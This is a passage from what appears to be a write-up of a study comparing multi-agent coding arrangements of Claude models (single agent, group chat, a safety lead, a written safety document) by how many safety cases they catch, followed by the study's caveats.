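| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
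| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Combining this role with a document written by the manager worked most reliably. Group chat and having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap.

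The explanation is plausible but not certain. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour after seeing how many cases each program had missed. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. The study covers only Claude models, and it treats a single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one.

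The results for the safety document also suggest that written rules have limits. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document raised the share of cases caught by making individual programmers more cautious. But teams that had only the document were no more likely to test the finished program.
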